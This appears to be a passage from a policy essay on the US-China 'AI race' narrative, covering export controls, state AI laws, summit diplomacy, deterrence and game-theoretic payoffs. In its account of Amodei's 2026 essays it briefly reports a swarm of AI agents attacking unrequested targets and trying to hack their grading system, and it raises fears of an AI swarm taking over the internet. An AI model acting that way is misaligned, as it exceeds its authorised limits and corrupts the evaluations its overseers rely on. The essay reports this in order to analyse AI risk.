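There is better evidence that Beijing sees American policy as a bid for dominance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, but said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An article in the state-run Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a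 tool for locking in existing advantages. Amodei was proposing restraint, but his condition made the proposal look like containment. State media show how Beijing wants others to see American policy, and its leaders may think something different in private.

### Race talk and American safety rules

The narrative could weaken safety rules in the United States whatever China does. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. The campaign therefore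 does not show that concern about China led to the veto.

The link is plainer in federal policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, then calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI. Two months earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, but the moratorium never became law.

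In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that the lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than removing the rules takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country might give up its safeguards for a lead that disappears within a year.

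This argument holds even if China is racing, but supporters of deregulation can cite the same shrinking gap as a reason not to slow down. Abiri's case on the second assumption is weaker, because much of the research on whether regulation helps or hinders innovation is about environmental rules.

In May 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a new example, saying that the race had been used to justify postponing a US executive order on AI. The order was to set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before their release. On May 21, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to Lawfare, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had lobbied him not to sign. The race was his public reason, but the lobbying may have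 mattered more.

Twelve days later, on June 2, the White House released an order that lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Fortune noted that it was not immediately clear how the order differed from the version Trump had rejected. If the changes were small, the race argument did little more than delay the order.

States have also passed AI safety laws, despite the Action Plan's hostility to state regulation. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. Still, SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required testing.

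### Cooperation with China

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network had ten founding members, including Kenya and the European Union, but no Chinese body. This is only weak evidence that rivalry keeps China out of safety work, because China had no single national institute to send at the time, and the United States might have preferred to start with its partners even without talk of a race.

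Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, offers more direct testimony. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, American race talk undermines the people in China whom Washington would most want to succeed. So far, this evidence is one remark by an unnamed person, reported in an article by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

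The narrative has also made it politically damaging in Washington to have contact with Chinese experts. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

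Within months, Bessent was negotiating with Beijing about AI. Trump and Xi had agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They agreed even though a White House memo had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported.

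At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

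Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though that phrase is very vague.

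The rivalry continued around the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

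In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and it has formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. To a suspicious observer, even this cooperation looks like racing. The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026) presented the new organisation as a bid for dominance. Chinese commentators were just as suspicious of Washington, and said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared losing.

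### One influence among several

The sales of H200 chips to China seem inconsistent with the idea that the narrative controls American policy. A government convinced that it was racing for permanent dominance would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to its rival, and Rendall and colleagues take the sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But officials also used the race to justify looser export controls, arguing that they would keep the world using American technology. If the same narrative can justify both withholding chips and selling them, other factors, such as trade negotiations or pressure from chip companies, must determine which policy the government chooses.

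The talks, the June order and the state laws show that race talk doesn't make safety measures impossible, but it may still limit how demanding they can be. The June order provides for a month of vetting, the California law mostly requires disclosure, and the summits produced a communications channel and a principle about weapons. None of these requires a company to slow the development of more capable models. Fear of losing to China could explain this, but so could companies' dislike of burdensome rules and the two governments' distrust of each other, without any story about a race to AGI.

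The evidence for the loop is weakest on the Chinese side. Chinese state media say that American export controls force Chinese firms to innovate, but that is a claim about chips and self-reliance. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese leaders began to justify a national push for AGI by citing American plans to win the race.

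## Should the US race even if China is not racing?

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, some of the most influential advocates of American AI leadership would still want the United States to get well ahead, because their arguments do not depend on what Beijing is doing today. These advocates address the general case against racing rather than Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, and some wrote before it appeared.

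The answer depends largely on what counts as racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races when it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI first. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own development and tries to slow its rivals. By this definition, a government can fund AI research and restrict chip exports without racing, if it is willing to hold back its own labs when safety requires it.

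### Beijing could change its mind

In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would recognise the importance of AGI and then make an extraordinary effort to build it. "China isn't at all out of the game yet," he wrote. The Politburo could change its mind quickly, but data centres and power plants take years to build, so if the US waited for proof that China was racing, it might start too late. The argument is stronger now than in 2024, since Chinese laboratories are only months behind and some of their leaders say they want to build superintelligence.

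Critics can accept most of this, because preparing for a race is different from running one, and some preparations would not threaten China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security for AI companies. A company at the highest level could withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states, but most observers put the companies at level two or three. If China does start racing, it could steal the models that an American race had produced, so the US should improve security before it speeds up development. Aschenbrenner also wanted much tighter security.

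An all-out American effort might also prompt China to start racing. The US therefore has good reason to prepare in case China changes its mind, but that possibility is a poor reason to race, because racing is what would most likely bring it about.

### A lead could buy time

Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A country with a rival close behind risks being overtaken if it stops to fix a dangerous system, but "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The United States could "cash in" part of its lead by spending longer on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

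Dario Amodei of Anthropic has developed this idea furthest. In his 2024 essay he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". When ChinaTalk asked how this fitted with the safety community's warnings about races, he said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls were not really opposed. He argued that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would rationally keep pushing, and almost nothing would stop them.

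By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

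He still feared a Chinese lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls.

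These positions are consistent, but the lead may be too small for the plan. Chinese models are only about three months behind, so a slowdown of a year or two that China did not match would be several times longer than the lead, even if American companies have somewhat better models in private. Amodei therefore needs either a Chinese slowdown or a much wider gap. His company, Anthropic, hopes for the wider gap, and has published a scenario for 2028 in which democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip controls and disrupted the distillation of American models. In Amodei's favor, Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

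Amodei's plan drew objections from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had declared that whoever wins AI wins. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had not demonstrated his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asked how a small lead in models would produce military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's September essay suggests that this omission is a real weakness.

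Aschenbrenner's version has more gaps. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable consequences. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. This last objection is weaker now that, according to Amodei, the White House has advocated steps similar to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

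Racing now in order to be safe later has a more basic problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who can't stop if it is. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability.

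If China is not racing, the argument for building a lead mostly supports slowing down. The lead was meant to let the US pause without being overtaken, and the US can already do that to some extent if its rival isn't racing.

### Rivalry without the rhetoric

Another reply is that the race narrative describes a rivalry that would exist without it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that because no authority stands above states, each must look after its own security and so tries to preserve its relative power, even if none wants to dominate. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, are the ones armed forces want. Without verification, each side would also fear that the other was working in secret.

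This explains well why the United States and China compete over AI, but not why they would race to AGI. Both countries are in the same international system, yet a US commission has publicly recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Beijing has announced nothing similar. Leaders' beliefs about what a technology can do partly determine what states race for, and the race narrative is one source of those beliefs. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly note in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state unaware of superintelligence's military importance would have no motive to race for it. Supporters of the structural view could answer that AI progress is now so visible that China's leaders will recognize this importance without American help. That may well be true by late 2026, and it would make the narrative less important than Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks.

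Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not conclude that the United States should race for a monopoly on superintelligence, even though Wang took out a newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence, they write, would need a huge facility that rivals could easily spot by satellite and could attack. China "would not sit idle" while the United States prepared to dictate terms to it.

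They expect states to deter each other instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage the AI projects of any country that sought dominance, first with covert operations and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Meanwhile, the United States would strengthen itself in less threatening ways, such as making more of its own chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves a closer look but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and hardware will eventually allow developers to do without enormous data centres, which are the easiest targets. If developers also became good at resisting cyberattacks, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and one side might fire them because it wrongly believed a data centre was training a dangerous model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or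 a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### Customers and standards

Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks, the White House advisers who defined victory as a world running on American technology, have the simplest answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh. Krishnan considered imminent AGI a distraction, so evidence that China isn't pursuing it doesn't weaken their reason for racing. The administration's AI Action Plan states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) also treated the global spread of AI as a separate contest from the one to build the best models.

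This reply does not depend on China racing to AGI, because China is competing for users. It is also the only one of the four replies that China's published policies support.

Competition for market share justifies much less than the strong race narrative does, because a country that is second in a market can still catch up. It is a reason to promote exports, fund research and perhaps make electricity cheaper, but not to accept a serious risk of catastrophe.

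The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that even the commercial advantage would last. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which makes it hard for them to leave. AI models have few network effects, and customers can switch to a cheaper or faster one. Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other globally competitive industry. They want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI regulation as it does for drugs, chemicals and cars.

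They also want the United States to compete by offering the safest and most reliable AI. That may be difficult, since they say users also care about cost and speed, where Chinese laboratories are strong. Some buyers would pay more for a safer model, but it is unclear whether enough of them would.

### Would winning be worth it?

Even a country certain to finish first would need to consider what it would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman grant the two main assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

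If superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might instead steal the research to keep up. Tighter security would help the United States protect its lead from theft, but would also make an attack more tempting.

Even if the United States got past that danger, its AI would be decisive only if it outclassed every other country's armed forces and AI systems at that moment, which probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Sudden jumps are the hardest to control, because safety methods that worked on one generation may fail on the next and there would be little time to replace them. If the Americans did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, so a race meant to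 protect democracy could make a coup at home much easier.

Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject this argument, but also loses the main reason for racing. The argument's weakest step is the one about war. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

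The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in "Racing toward clarity", an essay in a RAND collection. She argues that developing AGI faster could enhance strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think AGI might reduce wars caused by miscalculation, because it may be less prone than people to emotion and cognitive error. But that benefit would come only once AGI exists, and the danger of war is greatest before then. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead. Automated weapons would also leave less time to correct the mistake.

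There may not even be a lasting winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. A country with level 30 AI might dominate one stuck at level 15, but nobody has shown that it would dominate one at level 29. Leads that large are hard to keep. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. It said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the idea worked, and Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek had matched the approach four months later.

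Self-improving AI is the main reason to expect a different pattern. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would probably prevent a runaway lead. Amodei's report of a sharp acceleration since the summer makes the argument about diminishing returns harder to rely on. But Chinese laboratories have stayed close during the same months, so the report does not show that the leader will pull away.

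### If China is racing after all

The critics' case changes if China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider that situation unrealistic, because no country is certain to race and American restraint makes China less likely to do so.

In one of their tables, a country gets 3 if both hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races, although they say it is no longer the dominant strategy. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race, unless its choice affects what the rival does.

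Suppose China would race with probability *q* if the United States held back, and with a higher probability *r* if the United States raced. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*. Holding back is better only if *r* is more than one and a half times *q*. If China is 20% likely to race when the United States holds back, American racing would have to raise that above 30% for holding back to be better. That seems quite possible. But if China is already 70% likely to race, no increase would be large enough, and the United States should race.

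Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and add that these may make racing look too attractive, because human extinction could be much worse than defeat. If a race between two countries were likely enough to end in extinction, its value would fall below 0, and the United States should not race even if its rival were certain to.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about cooperation. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint so highly. That value already assumes their view of the dangers, so the calculation isn't evidence for that view.

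Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race, and China racing would affect each differently. The first is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win. This is a good reason not to start a race, but once China is racing it becomes a reason to compete. The second danger, war, remains and would probably grow with both countries racing. The third, losing control of the AI, exists no matter who builds it, so a second country rushing to build it adds to the danger.

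Governments might still take the gamble. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while abstaining carries a 20% risk that China builds it, which would be just as bad for the United States. A government concerned only with its own country's survival would go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this kind of reasoning, and contrast it with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test would accept no more than three chances in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

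The way out of the example is to reduce the 20%. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would be enormous and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the mechanisms for verifying such a treaty do not exist. Rendall and colleagues expect that, even if governments created them, better algorithms would eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to detect.
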